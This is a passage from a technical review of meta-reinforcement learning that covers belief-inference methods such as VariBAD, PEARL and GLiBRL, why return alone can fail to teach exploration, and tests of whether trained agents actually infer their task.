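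Even with 90% of Numpad's 704 possible sequences in training, the agents didn't fully generalise to the rest. To make learning easier, Humplik and colleagues had also shown the agent random parts of the sequence during training. When training reuses old experience, a network can fit the replay buffer well but do worse on histories from the current policy. The researchers reduced this gap with an *information bottleneck*, which adds noise to the network's internal summary and penalises the summary for carrying more information than needed.

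A designer could instead train the policy's own network to predict the labels as an extra output. Humplik and colleagues tried this, and it did worse than a separate belief network, so labels seem to help most when they train a module that only infers the task. Using labels also requires a consistent way to describe the training tasks.

### Predicting rewards and states: VariBAD

VariBAD does without labels. Zintgraf and colleagues reasoned that a good description of the task should make it possible to predict what rewards and states will follow from any action. They represent the task by an *embedding* z, a short list of numbers whose meaning the network works out for itself, and train three components together:

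- An encoder, which is a recurrent network, reads the history τₜ up to step t and outputs a mean and a variance for each number in z. These define a Gaussian distribution q(z | τₜ), which serves as the agent's belief.
- Two decoders receive a value of z drawn from q. One predicts each reward, and the other predicts each next state.
- The policy receives the current state and the means and variances from the encoder, so it has a measure of how uncertain the belief is.

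Ideally, training would maximise log p(τ), the log-probability that the model gives to the states and rewards of a whole lifetime τ, given the agent's actions. This would mean averaging over every possible z, which is intractable. Zintgraf and colleagues therefore use a lower bound. For any distribution q over z,

log p(τ) = log E_q[ p(τ | z) · p(z) / q(z) ] ≥ E_q[ log p(τ | z) ] − KL(q ‖ p)

The inequality holds because the logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms. KL(q ‖ p), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far q is from the prior p, and it is zero when they are the same. VariBAD puts in the belief at step t for q and the previous belief for p:

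ELBOₜ = E[ log p(τ | z) ] − KL( q(z | τₜ) ‖ q(z | τₜ₋₁) )

The name stands for "evidence lower bound", and the average is over z drawn from q(z | τₜ). The first belief is a standard Gaussian. The KL term discourages the encoder from changing its belief unless the change improves the predictions. The decoders supply the other term, which breaks up into single steps:

log p(τ | z) = log p(s₀ | z) + Σᵢ [ log p(sᵢ₊₁ | sᵢ, aᵢ, z) + log p(rᵢ₊₁ | sᵢ, aᵢ, sᵢ₊₁, z) ]

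This sum covers the whole lifetime, including steps after t that the encoder has not yet received. If the agent in the circle has searched the northern half of the rim, its embedding must therefore also help to predict rewards in the southern half. The full objective adds the bound at each step to the expected return J over the lifetime:

L = E[ J + λ · Σₜ ELBOₜ ]

where λ sets the weight of the predictions. In practice, Zintgraf and colleagues found it unnecessary to send the policy's gradients through the encoder. They trained the policy on recent experience and the encoder and decoders on a larger store of past lifetimes. At test time they drop the decoders and run only the encoder and the policy. Without the decoders and the bound, VariBAD would reduce to RL².

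From the third episode on, VariBAD performed as well as an agent that knew the goal on the small grid with a hidden goal. The Bayes-optimal agent did so from the second. In the simulated running tasks of 2019, only VariBAD and RL² adapted to the task within a single episode, and VariBAD learned faster and more stably than RL². VariBAD also performed nearly as well as a policy that received the true task description.

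But the decoders have to model whatever varies between tasks, even if it makes no difference to the best action, and the bound is only an approximation. *Meta-RL with Bayesian Linear Task Models* (You and Kurniawati, 2025) also warns of *posterior collapse*, in which the embedding stops carrying useful information about the task. In *First-Explore, then Exploit*, Norman and Clune could not get VariBAD to perform well even on a simple bandit problem with continuously varying payouts, despite tuning it. They suggest that the range of possible tasks was too large, since VariBAD's designers had tested it on small sets of tasks, such as 25 possible goal positions.

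### One sampled task per episode: PEARL

PEARL (Rakelly et al.) also uses an embedding, but its policy never receives the full belief. The agent draws one value of z per episode and follows the policy π(a | s, z), which makes PEARL a learned form of posterior sampling. The first draw comes from a standard Gaussian, so the agent starts by acting as if it faced a random task of the kind it met in training.

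The encoder reads each step (s, a, r, s′) separately and outputs a Gaussian with mean μₙ and variance σₙ² for step n. PEARL multiplies these Gaussians together, so the result doesn't depend on their order:

1/σ² = Σₙ 1/σₙ²  and  μ = σ² · Σₙ μₙ/σₙ²

Each step therefore adds certainty, and more precise evidence gets more weight. Ignoring the order of the evidence makes sense when the agent sees the full state, because a reward at a given place is the same evidence whenever it arrives. It doesn't make sense in Numpad, where part of the state is hidden and the secret is itself an order.

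A *critic*, a network that estimates the return from taking an action, supplies the encoder's main training signal. The encoder's loss is

( Q(s, a, z) − [ r + γ · V(s′, z) ] )² + β · KL( q(z | c) ‖ N(0, 1) )

where Q is the critic's estimate for the action taken, V is its estimate for the next state, c is the set of past steps and β sets the strength of the penalty. The embedding therefore needs to hold only what helps to predict value. Rakelly and colleagues found that this worked better than training the encoder to reconstruct states and rewards, or to maximise the policy's return directly.

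PEARL's great advantage in 2019 was that it needed little training data. Its critic and policy learn from all past experience, and only the encoder needs fairly recent data. On six simulated running tasks it used 20 to 100 times less experience than competing methods, and in five of the six its final performance was 50 to 100% better. However, Rakelly and colleagues measured performance after the agent had collected two episodes in the new task (K = 2 in the outer objective). The VariBAD paper counted rewards from the start, and in its comparison PEARL began to do well only in the third episode, so each method looks best under the objective it was designed for.

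When early rewards count, PEARL has all the weaknesses of posterior sampling. Humplik and colleagues compared it with their belief-network agent on a task where the agent had to find a goal on a semicircle. PEARL tried one point per episode, while the belief-network agent searched along the arc and adapted much faster. Still, PEARL needed randomness. A version with a single fixed embedding instead of a distribution couldn't solve the sparse-reward task at all. Rakelly and colleagues also had to give the agent more frequent rewards during training, because learning from sparse rewards alone was too hard.

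Multiplying the Gaussians can also count the prior more than once, a subtler problem that You and Kurniawati point out. Suppose task A starts out favoured by 99 to 1 and the left lever fails twice. Each failure divides the odds by 4, leaving them at about 6 to 1. But if the encoder gave the correct belief for each failure separately, 24.75 to 1, the product would be about 613 to 1, because each factor includes the prior. The encoder can learn to correct for this, but the right correction depends on the number of steps, and the encoder receives only one step at a time.

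### Recent variants

You and Kurniawati avoid approximate inference by choosing a simpler model of the task. In GLiBRL, their December 2025 method, a neural network φ turns each step into a list of features, and the expected reward is a weighted sum of these:

r = φ(s, a, s′) · w + noise

All tasks share the network φ, and the weights w differ between tasks. This is ordinary Bayesian linear regression on learned features, so Bayes' rule has an exact solution. Let μ be the current best estimate of w and Λ a matrix that records how certain it is. After N steps, whose features form the rows of a matrix Φ and whose rewards form a list r, the update is

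Λ′ = Λ + ΦᵀΦ  and  μ′ = Λ′⁻¹ (Λμ + Φᵀr)

With a single feature that always equals 1, this becomes μ′ = (Λμ + sum of rewards) / (Λ + N), so the prior counts as Λ earlier observations with average μ. GLiBRL handles changes in dynamics in the same way and also infers the amount of noise. The probability of the training data has an exact formula too, so You and Kurniawati train φ on it directly, without a variational bound. Old experience is easy to reuse because the order of the steps doesn't matter.

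On three simulated running tasks, GLiBRL matched or beat RL², VariBAD and a transformer agent using a tenth of their training steps. Part of this advantage comes from training the policy with an off-policy algorithm, whereas the other three used PPO. PEARL used the same off-policy algorithm as GLiBRL, which makes that comparison cleaner, and GLiBRL's return was up to 1.8 times as high. In MetaWorld, a set of robot-arm tasks, GLiBRL used PPO and had the highest overall success rate, though MAML had a slightly better average rank across individual tasks in the ten-task version.

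GLiBRL's inference is exact only if rewards are a weighted sum of the learned features plus Gaussian noise. GLiBRL also computes the uncertainty of its estimate μ, but the policy receives only μ because adding the uncertainty made training very unstable. The policy therefore has little information about that uncertainty when choosing whether to explore.

*Context Representation via Action-Free Transformer Encoder-Decoder for Meta Reinforcement Learning* (Soufi Enavati, Honari and Najjaran, 2025) introduces CRAFT, another method from December 2025, which forms its belief about the task using a transformer that reads only states and rewards, not actions. In many robot tasks the reward depends on what happened to the object and hardly at all on the exact command, so the states already contain most of the evidence. The belief model could then also learn from human demonstrations with no record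 of actions. The paper reports faster adaptation than comparable methods on MetaWorld. But the design would be useless for the two levers, where a payout gives no information about the task unless the agent knows which lever it pulled.

Soufi Enavati and colleagues also argue for keeping the policy's gradients out of the belief model, because these gradients are noisy and could tie the belief to the current policy's behaviour. PEARL is a partial counterexample, since its encoder did best when trained with the critic's gradients. Training with these gradients keeps the embedding focused on what affects reward, while a separate loss keeps it stable as the policy changes. Humplik and colleagues' results support separation when labels are available, but nobody has shown that it is better in general.

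*RL³* (Bhatia, Nashed and Zilberstein, 2023) gives the RL² agent an extra input, computed by an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm that runs inside each lifetime. This algorithm estimates the current task's rewards and dynamics from the steps so far, then calculates Q(s, a), the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. A transformer receives these Q-value estimates, a count of how often the agent has tried each action, and the usual history. The outer loop trains the transformer on return, and the estimates are reset for each new task.

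The history and the estimates are meant to complement each other. Early in a lifetime the estimates are poor, but the agent can rely on what it learned about the task distribution. Later the history becomes long and hard to use, but the estimates are accurate and directly indicate the best action. In bandits where each arm either gives a reward or doesn't, the estimates and counts are enough for Bayes-optimal play even without the history.

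The results mostly fit this account. On five-armed bandits, RL³ and a transformer version of RL² scored about the same (393.2 and 392.1 over 500 pulls). On random problems with 10 states, they performed similarly in lifetimes of up to 500 steps, but in longer lifetimes RL³ kept improving while RL² got worse. In a 13 × 13 grid with obstacles and slippery tiles, RL³ did much better and needed only 30% as many training iterations to match RL². RL³ took about twice as much computation per lifetime, but a version that grouped neighbouring tiles added only 10% and in most cases performed nearly as well. Bhatia and colleagues tested only small problems with discrete states that the agent could fully observe, so it is unclear how well RL³ would work on a robot.

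### Why return alone can fail to teach exploration

RL² has no separate incentive to explore. Hoppmann and Scholz describe the need to explore as implicit in maximising reward over several episodes. But an agent gains nothing from exploring until it has learned to use what it finds.

The oracle bandit shows how large this obstacle is. Suppose that an untrained agent has ten pulls. If it pulls ordinary arms at random it earns 14 on average. If it first asks the eleventh arm, it receives 0.55, and then each of the nine remaining pulls earns 1 + 4q, where q is the probability of choosing the target. Asking pays only if

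0.55 + 9 × (1 + 4q) > 14

which requires q to be above about 12.4%. Guessing at random gives 10%. The agent therefore needs to become only slightly better than chance at reading the answer before the outer loop starts to reward the question. This may be part of the reason that return alone was enough for Wang and colleagues' agent, though their version had five pulls and a somewhat higher threshold of 15.3%.

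Norman and Clune built problems where the obstacle is much larger. In one, Dark Treasure Rooms, the agent moves around a grid and can't see what it will find. Each hidden item gives a reward between −4 and 2, with every value equally likely, and comes back in the next episode. Trying a new item therefore loses the agent 1 on average. One item in three gives a positive reward, averaging 1, so a perfect agent that returns only to those items gains an average of one third per later episode for each item it has tried. It needs more than three later episodes to gain more than it lost, and an agent that often forgets where the good items are may never do so.

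Exploring lowers the untrained agent's return, so the outer loop trains the agent to explore less. This leaves the agent even fewer chances to learn to use what it finds.

A 2024 bandit experiment by Norman and Clune shows why RL² can fail to explore. One safe arm always paid 0.5. The other arms' average payouts varied around zero, but the best of them paid much more than 0.5. Over 100 pulls, RL² collected 56.1 on average, and in four of five training runs it pulled only the safe arm, for a total of exactly 50. Thompson sampling collected 123.3. When they lowered the safe arm's payout to zero, RL² learned to explore and did well. The same kind of network could therefore learn the right strategy, but having to give up the safe arm's reward first prevented it from doing so.

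### Ways to make exploration pay

First-Explore, Norman and Clune's method, trains two policies. The exploitation policy is trained to maximize its return in a single episode, given the record of earlier exploration. The exploration policy is judged only by whether adding its latest episode to that record improves the exploitation policy's return, so it isn't penalized for low rewards. Both policies use the same transformer with different output layers. After each batch of training, the policies learn to imitate their own successful episodes. An exploitation episode is successful if it matches or beats the previous best return, and an exploration episode is successful if it leads the exploitation policy to beat that best.

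Once training is over, Norman and Clune test how many episodes of exploration give the highest total reward, and the combined agent explores for that many episodes before switching to exploitation. The results are mean total rewards over a lifetime:

| Problem | First-Explore | RL² | VariBAD | HyperX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit with a safe arm | 127.7 | 56.1 | not reported | not reported |
| Dark Treasure Rooms | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
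| Ray Maze | 0.47 | 0 | 0 | 0.07 |

In Ray Maze, the agent navigates a maze with three visible reward locations, each of which has a 30% chance of giving 1 and otherwise gives −1. RL² and VariBAD learned to spin in place to avoid reaching any of them. The best possible score was at most 0.64.

These problems are built to expose one failure, so the table doesn't show that First-Explore is better in general. First-Explore also has drawbacks. The exploration policy plans only for the next exploitation episode, and may miss a plan in which one exploratory episode prepares for another. Because the switch is fixed, the agent can't react to an early discovery. More seriously, a policy that ignores its own rewards also ignores penalties for doing damage. Norman and Clune give the example of a robot chef that tries out dangerous mistakes in a real kitchen, and suggest adding a separate safety penalty.

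DREAM, which Liu, Raghunathan, Liang and Finn published in 2021, uses task labels during training to separate learning to explore from learning to solve the task. An encoder compresses each label into a short code that keeps only what the exploitation policy needs, so that policy can learn to solve tasks before the agent has explored them. The exploration policy earns reward for experience that makes the code easier to predict. At test time, the agent infers the code from its exploration and passes it to the exploitation policy. Norman and Clune class DREAM among methods that maximise reward only in the final episode, so it suits cases where reward lost during exploration doesn't matter.

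Another remedy is an *exploration bonus*, an extra reward during training for reaching unfamiliar situations. HyperX adds such a bonus to VariBAD and gradually reduces it to zero. A bonus helps when rewards are so rare that a random agent almost never finds one. It helps less when exploring lowers the ordinary reward, because that reward still discourages exploration. In Dark Treasure Rooms, HyperX scored lowest of the trained agents. It moved around more than RL² and VariBAD, but it mostly revisited places it already knew and didn't learn to exploit what it found.

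*Hindsight relabelling* also addresses rare rewards. If an agent in the circle looks for a goal in the north and ends up in the east, the designer can store the attempt as if the goal had been in the east and recalculate the rewards. The failed attempt then becomes an example of success in another task. This requires a way to calculate what reward the same actions would have earned in that task, and it mainly suits off-policy training. Relabelling can also harm task inference, because a belief network learns from how often each task occurs with a given history. If the designer always moves the goal to where the agent stopped, those proportions will be wrong, and goals in the stored experience will tend to be wherever the agent happened to go.

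### Language agents that write their own memory

LaMer (ICLR 2026) applies the cross-episode idea to language models. The outer loop trains the model over several attempts at the same task, so the model can be rewarded for actions in an early attempt that help a later one succeed. Between attempts, the agent writes a reflection and adapts by reading it, with no further change to its weights. The reflection carries information from one attempt to the next, as the hidden state does in RL².

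People can read a memory written as text, which is a practical advantage over a list of activations. But the text may leave out something the agent uses, or contain a lesson the agent ignores. Researchers could check for both problems by repeating Kwon and colleagues' test with false rewards on agents that write reflections.

### Which design suits which situation

| Situation | Suitable design | Main risk |
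|---|---|---|
| Simulated experience is cheap and lifetimes are short | RL² with a recurrent network or transformer | It may never learn to explore if exploring costs reward |
| The designer can describe every training task | Belief network trained on labels | Overfitting when the training tasks are too few |
| There are no labels and rewards count from the first step | VariBAD | The decoders spend effort on irrelevant differences |
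| Training data is scarce and the first few episodes are free | PEARL | It tests one guess at a time and won't take an action just to gain information |
| Training data is scarce and learned features can explain the rewards | GLiBRL | The policy doesn't receive the full uncertainty |
| Lifetimes are long and states are few and fully visible | RL³ | The extra computation grows with the number of states |
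| Exploration costs reward at first | First-Explore, or DREAM if labels exist and only the final episode counts | The exploration policy may ignore harm |
| Rewards are rare but looking for them is cheap | Exploration bonus or hindsight relabelling | Relabelling can distort the belief |
| A language model can retry the same task | Cross-episode training with written reflection, as in LaMer | The reflection may not match what drives the next attempt |

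## Checking that the trained agent infers the task

An agent can score highly without inferring its task, because the observations may reveal the task or one action may be good enough in nearly every task. It makes sense to check the benchmark first, then the agent's behaviour, then its memory, because the later checks take more work and mean little if an earlier one fails.

### Does the benchmark require inference?

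A benchmark can hide the task from the agent and still not test inference. Smirnov, Ennadir and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Dynamics Randomization Test Context Inference?*, show this with a small grid world where each episode has its own hidden wind, which tends to push the agent one way after each action. A model with a memory could infer the wind from past moves, but a model without one can predict the agent's next position almost as well as one that is given the wind. This is because an agent that has drifted for a while is usually downwind, so its position already reveals a lot about the wind, and once it is against the downwind wall, the wind can't push it any further.

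Smirnov and colleagues call the information that is still missing *predictive headroom*. It is the amount by which knowing the hidden task would improve the best possible prediction of the next state, for a model that already has the current state and action:

headroom = E[ KL( Pₘ(s′ | s, a) ‖ P̄(s′ | s, a) ) ]

Here E averages over the tasks, states and actions in the collected data. Pₘ is the prediction of a model that knows the task is m. P̄ is the best prediction without that knowledge, which averages over the tasks according to d(m | s, a), the share of visits to that state and action that came from task m:

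P̄(s′ | s, a) = Σₘ d(m | s, a) · Pₘ(s′ | s, a)

Headroom is zero if the state reveals the task or if all the tasks have the same dynamics in the states the agent visits.

In the wind world, Smirnov and colleagues collected 5,000 episodes of random actions. With all interior positions, actions and winds weighted equally, the gain from knowing the wind was 0.871 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Weighting positions and actions by how often the agent met them lowered the gain to 0.620 nats. Also accounting for which winds tend to bring an agent to each position lowered it to 0.077 nats, which is the headroom. When the researchers moved the agent to a random position every two steps, so that its position held little evidence about the wind, the headroom rose to 0.723 nats. The moves also changed which positions the agent visited, so only part of the rise can be attributed with certainty to the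 reduced evidence.

In another version, actions failed with a hidden probability. Headroom was only 0.055, but the figure with equal weights was already as low as 0.062 because the tasks differed too little from one step to the next.

The same quantity can be written for rewards:

reward headroom = E[ KL( Pₘ(r | s, a) ‖ P̄(r | s, a) ) ]

This extends the measure. Smirnov and colleagues kept the rewards the same in every task and didn't use them, so their experiments don't test how well the extension works. In the two-lever problem, where one lever gives a reward with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2, random pulling gives a reward headroom of 0.193 nats per pull. The headroom would be zero if a light showed which lever was better.

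The reward version can mislead in at least two ways. The first occurs when we measure it on a trained agent. Suppose the agent has learned to pull the better lever 90% of the time. Most pulls of the left lever then come from task A, so the action reveals the task and headroom falls to 0.073, but the agent needed its memory to choose that action. Random actions avoid this problem because they contain no information about the task. The second occurs when reward is sparse. In the circle example, an agent that moves at random seldom reaches the rim, so its data would show almost no reward headroom even though finding the goal is the whole task.

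Training an agent without a memory and comparing returns is therefore also worthwhile. With the two levers, the best such agent earns 5 over ten pulls, while the Bayes-optimal agent earns about 7.21. This comparison also catches reward differences that don't affect what the agent should do, such as a bonus that some tasks add to both levers.

A benchmark can be designed to require task inference. In *Connect the Dots*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter language model on a grid game in which four action labels stand for up, down, left and right. Each environment shuffles the labels, and the model plays several maps in the same environment, writing itself hints between maps. Training raised its success rate from about 18% to 45% on the first map and from 28% to 76% on the fourth. The larger improvement on later maps suggests that the model carried over what it had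 learned about the labels, and its hints did record this.

### Does the behaviour match the optimum?

If the benchmark does require inference and the Bayes-optimal policy can be computed, an evaluator can compare the agent with that policy. Mikulik and colleagues chose 14 tasks where this is possible. In ten, a recurrent network predicted the next observation in a series, such as tosses of a coin with an unknown bias. The other four were two-armed bandits. Every lifetime lasted 20 steps, and the researchers trained ten networks on each task.

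For the prediction tasks, they measured the KL divergence between the network's predictions and the optimal ones at each step. For the bandits, they compared expected rewards, because several policies can be optimal. The reference policy for the bandits was the Gittins method, which only closely approximates the optimum over 20 pulls. In both cases the trained networks were almost indistinguishable from the optimum. Networks with different starting weights behaved differently early in training, then converged on the same behaviour. In the examples shown, the trained networks also kept performing well for 30 steps.

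These results support the argument that a perfectly trained memory agent is Bayes-optimal, but the tasks were easy. A conference reviewer of the paper by Mikulik and colleagues asked why anyone would expect a network to fall short of the optimum on such simple problems, and noted that they had tested their network only on the kinds of task it was trained on. Another reviewer called the 100 million training steps for a two-armed bandit "eye-watering". Mikulik and colleagues also warn that the argument's assumptions may fail in more complex problems.

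Average return is also a coarse measure, because different ways of using evidence can earn similar totals. A finer check is to give the agent the same evidence in different orders, since order doesn't matter when the task is fixed. With the two levers, a payout and a failure on the left return the belief to where it started, whichever comes first. An agent that acts on its belief should therefore act the same way after either history.

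Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) turned this into a statistical test in *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?*. They applied it to transformers trained to predict the best action from a record of past pulls, which in theory should learn to do posterior sampling. They sorted each of 5,000 histories by size of reward. Where rewards could take any value, they also replaced each arm's rewards with different ones that had the same average. Neither change would affect a Bayesian agent's belief in these problems, but both systematically shifted the transformers' action probabilities for every type of bandit and every length of history. When they redesigned the transformer to ignore order, it passed the sorting test automatically but still failed when they replaced the rewards.

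One variant failed these tests even though its regret in Gaussian bandits closely followed that of Thompson sampling. Good decisions therefore don't prove that an agent is doing Bayesian inference. But a test with 5,000 histories can detect very small deviations, so a tiny p-value shows that a deviation is real, not that it is large.

Chen, Du and colleagues also tested whether action probabilities drift. A correct belief doesn't drift on average. For example, if the belief in task A is 0.8, a pull of the left lever is rewarded with probability 0.68, which raises the belief to about 0.94. If the pull isn't rewarded, the belief falls to 0.5. Weighted by their probabilities, these two values average 0.8. A posterior sampler pulls left with probability equal to its belief in A, so its action probabilities shouldn't drift either. In two variants that could also predict rewards, the action probabilities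 drifted in all but two of the settings tested.

This drift test doesn't suit agents trained on return. A Bayes-optimal agent with a belief of 0.8 always pulls left, but it has a 32% chance of having no preference after the pull. Its action probabilities therefore drift even though its belief doesn't. The reordering test does apply to *RL²*, except where two actions are equally good.

### Does the memory hold the belief?

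Researchers usually look for a belief in a network's memory by *decoding*, which means training a second network, the decoder, to calculate the belief from the hidden state. If this works, the hidden state contains the necessary information, but the agent may not have done any inference. Mikulik and colleagues found that on many tasks, decoding worked about as well on untrained networks as on trained ones. They suspect that a large recurrent network with random weights gives almost every history its own hidden state. A flexible decoder could then recover the history and do the Bayesian updating itself.

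The agent may also not use information that a decoder can find. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied a language model that had to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal on a grid it could see in full. Before the model started reasoning, the researchers could decode with 100% accuracy whether it had the key and whether the door was open. Editing the model's activations during its reasoning gave them only limited control over its next action, whereas inserting written reasoning from a different decision redirected it. In three of the failures they examined, the model correctly reported that a direction was blocked and then chose it anyway. The decoded facts were about a visible grid rather than a hidden task, but the same gap could arise in a meta-RL agent.

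Mikulik and colleagues used a more demanding test, based on the idea of *simulation* in computer science. They treated each agent as a machine that has an internal state, updates it after every input and produces an output. Machine M simulates machine N if every state of N has a counterpart in M, and the same inputs then lead to matching states and the same outputs. For neural networks the match can only be approximate, so they measured it as follows:

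1. Give the trained network and the Bayes-optimal agent the same histories, and record both internal states at every step.
2. Train a converter, a small network that turns one agent's state into the other's.
3. On new histories, measure the *state error*, the mean squared difference between the converted states and the real ones.
4. Put each converted state into the agent it was made for, and measure the *output error*, the difference between that agent's output and the original agent's.

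They converted in both directions between the network's memory and the Bayes-optimal predictor's belief. Converting memory into belief is decoding with an added check on the output. Converting belief into memory is harder if the network stores anything beyond the belief. For example, the Bayes-optimal predictor is in the same state after heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads, because only the counts matter. A network that also stores the order is in a different state after each sequence, and the counts don't determine which of the two states a converter should produce.

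Mikulik and colleagues found that both errors were almost negligible when they mapped memory to belief, but the output error was often substantial in the other direction. They think the networks had learned a correct but redundant summary of the evidence.

The output error from belief to memory also gives some evidence about whether the agent uses the belief, because measuring it involves inserting a state into the network and observing what the network does. But the method was crude. Mikulik and colleagues set between two and four main components of the memory from the belief and left the rest at their average values, which could have caused some of the error. A reviewer was also concerned that the converter, which had three hidden layers, might be powerful enough to find a match by itself. An untrained network and an agent that can remember only the last few steps are useful baselines for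 checking this.

This kind of error is less likely if the relation between memory and belief is simple. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (Yan, Yang and Zhong, 2026) reports a simple relation in small transformers that predicted sequences such as rolls of biased dice. Each die used in training had its own direction in the network's activity. The hidden state was roughly a weighted average of these directions, with weights close to the Bayesian probabilities of the dice. For unfamiliar dice, the network relied on a nearly separate set of directions. These transformers only made predictions, so the findings may not hold for agents that choose actions.

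### Adding prediction to training

Redundant information in the agent's memory does no harm on the training tasks, but it might matter on new ones. In *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (October 2025), Kuo and colleagues tested whether training the memory to make predictions would bring it closer to the belief. Their agent resembles VariBAD. Its recurrent network feeds a narrow *bottleneck* layer, which is trained only to predict the next observation and reward. The policy takes this layer's output as its input. They compared this agent with an *RL²* agent that had the same layers but learned from return alone.

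They used six kinds of task, all with a known optimum:

- an ordinary two-armed bandit with 40 pulls
- a bandit in which the odds on each arm switch at random
- Tiger, in which the agent chooses between a door hiding a treasure (a reward of 10) and one hiding a tiger (−100), and can pay 1 to listen for the tiger
- a version of Tiger in which the tiger changes doors with probability 0.1 at each step
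- the oracle bandit, with six pulls
- a cart that has to find a hidden goal at one end of a track, using noisy rewards that depend on its distance from the goal

Listening gives the right answer with probability 0.8 in the easier versions of Tiger and 0.7 in the harder ones. Opening a door has a positive expected reward only if the agent is more than 10/11 sure that the treasure is behind it. If the tiger stays put and both doors are equally likely to hide the treasure at the start, the agent needs two more reports favoring one door than the other at an accuracy of 0.8, and three more at 0.7.

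The table gives the state error from belief to bottleneck, in hundredths. Lower values mean a closer match.

| Task | Did *RL²* approach the best return? | Error, *RL²* | Error, with prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-armed bandit | Yes | 5.38 | 0.81 |
| Switching bandit, identical arms | Yes | 2.38 | 1.09 |
| Tiger, accuracy 0.7 | Yes | 4.51 | 2.97 |
| Moving tiger, accuracy 0.7 | No | 7.10 | 2.30 |
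| Oracle bandit | No | 51.29 | 2.33 |
| Hidden-goal cart | Yes | 30.51 | 13.16 |

The agent with prediction approached the best return on all six tasks. On the tasks where *RL²* did too, its memory was still further from the belief when compared in the direction from belief to memory. In the direction from memory to belief, *RL²* often did just as well, with 0.19 against 0.21 on the switching bandit. In such cases, the memory of *RL²* seems to have contained the belief, mixed with information the agent didn't need.

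The compact summary appeared only in the bottleneck. In the recurrent layer, the agent with prediction was sometimes further from the belief than *RL²* was (21.37 against 11.43 on the two-armed bandit). An evaluator who tested only that layer could reach the opposite conclusion.

On the oracle bandit, *RL²* learned to pull the informative arm first but didn't use the answer consistently. Wang and colleagues' agent succeeded on a very similar problem, but Kuo and colleagues point out that it received the answer in a more structured form. Their own agent received only the reward, such as 0.3 to indicate arm 3. The difficulty was learning to interpret the answer, and prediction helps because an agent that can interpret it can predict which arm will give a reward of 5.

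Kuo and colleagues also trained the memory with gradients from both the policy and the predictions. This did not consistently improve results, which is some evidence for training the memory on the predictions alone. Adding prediction lengthened training by 30 to 40%.

To test whether a better memory helps on new tasks, they trained both agents on the moving tiger with a listening accuracy of 0.7 and tested them at 0.8 without further training. The agent with prediction scored −15.94 on average, close to the optimum, and *RL²* scored −25.56. However, *RL²* had also fallen short on the training task, so part of this gap may not be due to transfer. Another of their tests has the same problem. They trained agents on oracle bandits with targets among arms 1 to 5, then continued training with targets among arms 6 to 10. The agent with prediction learned the new arms much faster, but *RL²* never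 mastered the full oracle bandit either. A fairer test would start from two agents with equal returns and different memories.

### When one action is right too often

Training can also produce an agent that ignores the evidence because one action is nearly always right. Suppose that 99% of training tasks on the two levers are task A. Over ten pulls, an agent that always pulls left earns 7.94 on average, and an agent that knows the task earns 8. The two averages are nearly equal, but in task B the agent that always pulls left earns only 2.

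Chen, Shi and colleagues analyse how such a preference arises in a very small problem. The agent sees a context, either (0.6, 0.4) or (0.4, 0.6), and chooses one of two actions. The two numbers are the rewards for actions 1 and 2, so the better action depends on the context. If z₁ and z₂ are the numbers shown, the agent's log-odds of choosing action 1 are

w₁z₁ − w₂z₂ + b₁ − b₂

Training adjusts w₁, w₂, b₁ and b₂, which all start at zero. The w terms let the choice depend on the context, while the b terms add a preference that is the same in both contexts.

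If the two contexts are equally common in training, the b terms stay at zero on average, the w terms grow, and the agent learns the right action for each context. Suppose instead that the context (0.6, 0.4) comes up 80% of the time. According to the equations, the log-odds of action 1 initially rise at a rate of 0.076 in that context and 0.074 in the other, where action 1 is wrong. The b terms contribute 0.06 to each rate. Because the contexts look so similar, the quickest way to increase reward is to favour action 1 in both.

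In a simulation with this 80:20 mix, the preference for action 1 still overrode the rarer context after 800,000 updates. In theory the agent would eventually recover, because the w terms can keep growing. But with weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, the preference became permanent. Agents trained with one context at least 70% of the time ended up strongly favouring the same action in both contexts, though the effect was slight at 60%.

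The agent in this problem sees the context and doesn't have to infer it, so the exact thresholds won't carry over to meta-RL. An agent may be even more likely to learn the shortcut when the evidence about the task is noisy and arrives late, though the analysis doesn't cover that case.

Pulling left first doesn't show that an agent has a fixed preference, because the Bayes-optimal agent for the same 99% mix also starts on the left. That agent has a strong prior, and it switches after four failures in a row. An evaluator can tell the two apart by giving the agent a history of five failures on the left and checking whether it switches. Making the tasks equally common in training removes the incentive to learn a fixed preference, but it also changes the prior. If task A is far more common in use, an agent trained on an equal mix will switch away from the left lever too soon.

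### A short checklist

1. Train the same agent without a memory. If it scores about as well, change the benchmark before testing anything else.
2. Measure reward headroom under random actions, and check separately the places where reward is rare.
3. Report the return for each task, including the rare ones, next to the Bayes-optimal return where someone can compute it.
4. Reorder the evidence in a history, which shouldn't change the agent's choice if the task is fixed. Then reverse the evidence, which should.
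5. Run the simulation test in both directions and on more than one layer, with an untrained network as a baseline.
6. Plant a different belief in the memory and see whether the agent's actions follow. Even if they do, this doesn't settle what goal the agent is pursuing.

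## Handling a reward that changes while the agent is acting

Most agents tested so far had a task that stayed the same for their whole lifetime. An agent that infers fixed tasks perfectly will be slow to detect a change in the reward function that comes without a memory reset, because it has learned that such changes don't happen.

### Why the agent is slow to notice

Suppose an agent on the two levers starts with an even belief, and the left lever pays ten times in a row. Each payout multiplies the odds on task A by 4, so the odds reach 4¹⁰, or about a million to one. Now the machine switches to task B. Each failure on the left divides the odds by 4, so ten straight failures only bring them back to even, and the agent needs an eleventh before it prefers the right lever. Because the left lever still pays 20% of the time, the agent usually takes longer than that, about 18 pulls on average.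 During those pulls it gets an average of 11 fewer payouts than an agent that knew about the switch.

The delay grows with experience. After 100 pulls in task A, results favouring A outnumber the others by about 60, and it takes roughly another 100 pulls in task B to cancel them. This behaviour is correct by the standards of the agent's training, because if tasks never change, a long run of failures can only be bad luck.

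An agent that allows for change needs one more step in its update. Let c be the probability that the task switches between one pull and the next. The agent applies Bayes' rule to the latest result as before, which gives a belief b⁺ in task A, and then adjusts it:

b′ = (1 − c) · b⁺ + c · (1 − b⁺)

The first term covers the case where the task was A and stayed A, and the second the case where it was B and became A. With more than two tasks, the adjustment is

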